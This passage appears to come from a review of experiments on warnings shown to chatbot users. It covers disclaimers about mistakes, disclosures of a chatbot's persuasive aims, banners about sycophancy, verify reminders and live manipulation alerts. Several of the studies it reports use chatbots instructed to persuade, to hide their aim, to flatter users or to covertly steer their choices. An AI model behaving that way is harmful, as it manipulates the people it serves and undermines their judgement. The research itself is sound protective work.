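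A flat average could still be a good result, because some people may have been too confident to begin with. Among those who saw only the usual line, the people who knew least about how language models work trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards narrowed both gaps, and among people who knew more, those who had seen the cards were more confident. This is roughly the desired pattern, but the analysis was exploratory and the knowledge test had only two questions.

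Participants rated how willing they would be to follow a chatbot's advice, but none of the outcomes measured behaviour. Participants did not ask the chatbot anything about their own health or decide whether to act on an answer. They had also just read several cards about the dangers of chatbots, so some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

### Warnings about a chatbot's motives

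Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about chatbots instructed to change users' minds. They ran two experiments, with 1,992 and 1,216 Americans. Before talking to the chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". The warning added that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models' answers may emphasise one side of an issue.

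The chatbot discussed housing policy in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, in the second. It argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points). They did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

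The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. Without a warning, views moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced that by about 2 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the claim that warnings halve persuasion is less secure than its margin of error suggests. In the first experiment, people also made one choice with real consequences, which of two housing charities should receive $100, but the reported result averages that choice with four opinions.

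Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue. This information had no detectable extra effect. Their views moved 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning, while the views of people who saw only the general warning moved 3.2 points less. The general warning already mentioned motives, so this result can't show whether mentioning motives matters.

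A British experiment provides better evidence on that question. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults each talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies, and randomly varied what they saw on screen.

| What people saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
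| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label on its own follows the approach of a European Union rule that took effect on 2 August 2026, which requires companies to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its methods and the instruction it had been given to hide that aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Together with the American result, the experiment suggests that people become more resistant once they know a chatbot may have an agenda, and that they may not need to know what the agenda is.

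The usual warning that chatbots can make mistakes also repeats what most people already believe. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

Warnings about flattery have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation that read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A stronger version added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to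 apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. That contrast may be too sharp, because the banners' effects on trust were small (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) and their effects on people's belief that they were in the right were only slightly smaller (−0.08 and −0.09). The experiment had too few participants to rule out an effect of about −0.2 on that belief. Still, flattery may be harder to resist than a political argument, because people readily accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

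### Lower trust and better-judged trust

A warning can lower trust without improving anyone's decisions. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot says avoids its mistakes but also misses its correct answers. Better-judged trust means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The health study could not measure this because it did not ask people to tell good answers from bad ones. Orchinik and Rand could not measure it either, because every chatbot in their experiments had instructions to persuade. Their participants might have resisted a balanced chatbot just as much.

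To measure whether people get better at judging which advice to trust, researchers need questions with known answers and a mix of good and bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the law school admission test. People answered, saw an AI model's advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and answered again. They received a small bonus for correct answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw the advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

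| Logic questions | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Uncertain words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| First rate divided by second | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 |

The reminder seems to have improved people's judgement, since they followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the correct advice. With highlighting, people followed even less of the wrong advice, but they also appeared to follow less of the correct advice. Highlighting would look like the better warning from the second row alone.

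The reminder was less useful in a second task, in which the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. It reduced the rate at which people moved their estimates more than halfway towards helpful advice from 80% to 74%, and towards unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they look more like lower trust in the advice than better judgement of it.

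The improvement on the logic questions may not be reliable either. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons. The reminder also did not significantly increase the share of questions people got right. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could only "verify" an answer by thinking about it again.

A warning that ChatGPT shows its users had no detectable effect on medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 of them to diagnose three written cases, then showed them advice, labelled as ChatGPT's, that disagreed with their answer. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time if they saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" and 15.3% of the time if they did not. Both groups followed so little of the advice that a warning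 could not have reduced it much. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment measured how much students relied on the advice, not whether they should have.

### What separates these warnings from extinction warnings

The British experiment is quite good evidence that a warning works better if it tells people something relevant they did not already know. The evidence is more mixed on whether four other differences between chatbot warnings and extinction warnings matter: timing, a specific action, feedback and a disinterested source.

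Chatbot warnings reach people just before or during a decision, while most extinction warnings reach people who have no immediate decision about AI to make. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of warnings with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot followed a script that steered them, for example by favouring a brand. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation. When it alerted people as the steering happened, they accepted 54% of the steered recommendations, compared with 72% without a warning. Briefing people beforehand did not clearly reduce this share.

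This makes timing a plausible cause but doesn't establish it. Each group had only about 30 people, and a clear effect in one group but not in another may not mean that the two groups differ. When live alerts also required a written response, the acceptance rate was 63%, which was not clearly different from the rate with no warning. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though people read it before the conversation began. The alerts also seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages.

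Chatbot users can act on a warning by, for example, looking up an answer or asking for the other side of an argument. None of these experiments isolated the effect of recommending an action, which would require giving two groups the same warning with and without the recommendation. The reminder used by Bo and colleagues and the line shown to the medical students both told people to check, but only the reminder had a detectable effect. Telling people where to look may help more. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed earlier studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

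Feedback has the strongest support as a way to help people judge when to trust a chatbot, though the experiments that support it did not include a warning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to trust. People can't get this kind of feedback about extinction, because it can happen only once. Many chatbot users don't get it either, since someone who follows poor diet advice may never find out that it was poor.

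The experiments can't show whether a disinterested source helps, because none of them varied who gave the warning. The researchers who wrote the warnings were not selling the chatbot, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that ordinary users get disclaimers from the organisation that markets the system, and that advertising it as reliable may undo the doubt the disclaimers are meant to raise. Disclosures about motives are also weak because they depend on what the chatbot's operator chooses to reveal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that they should be legally binding and open to audit.
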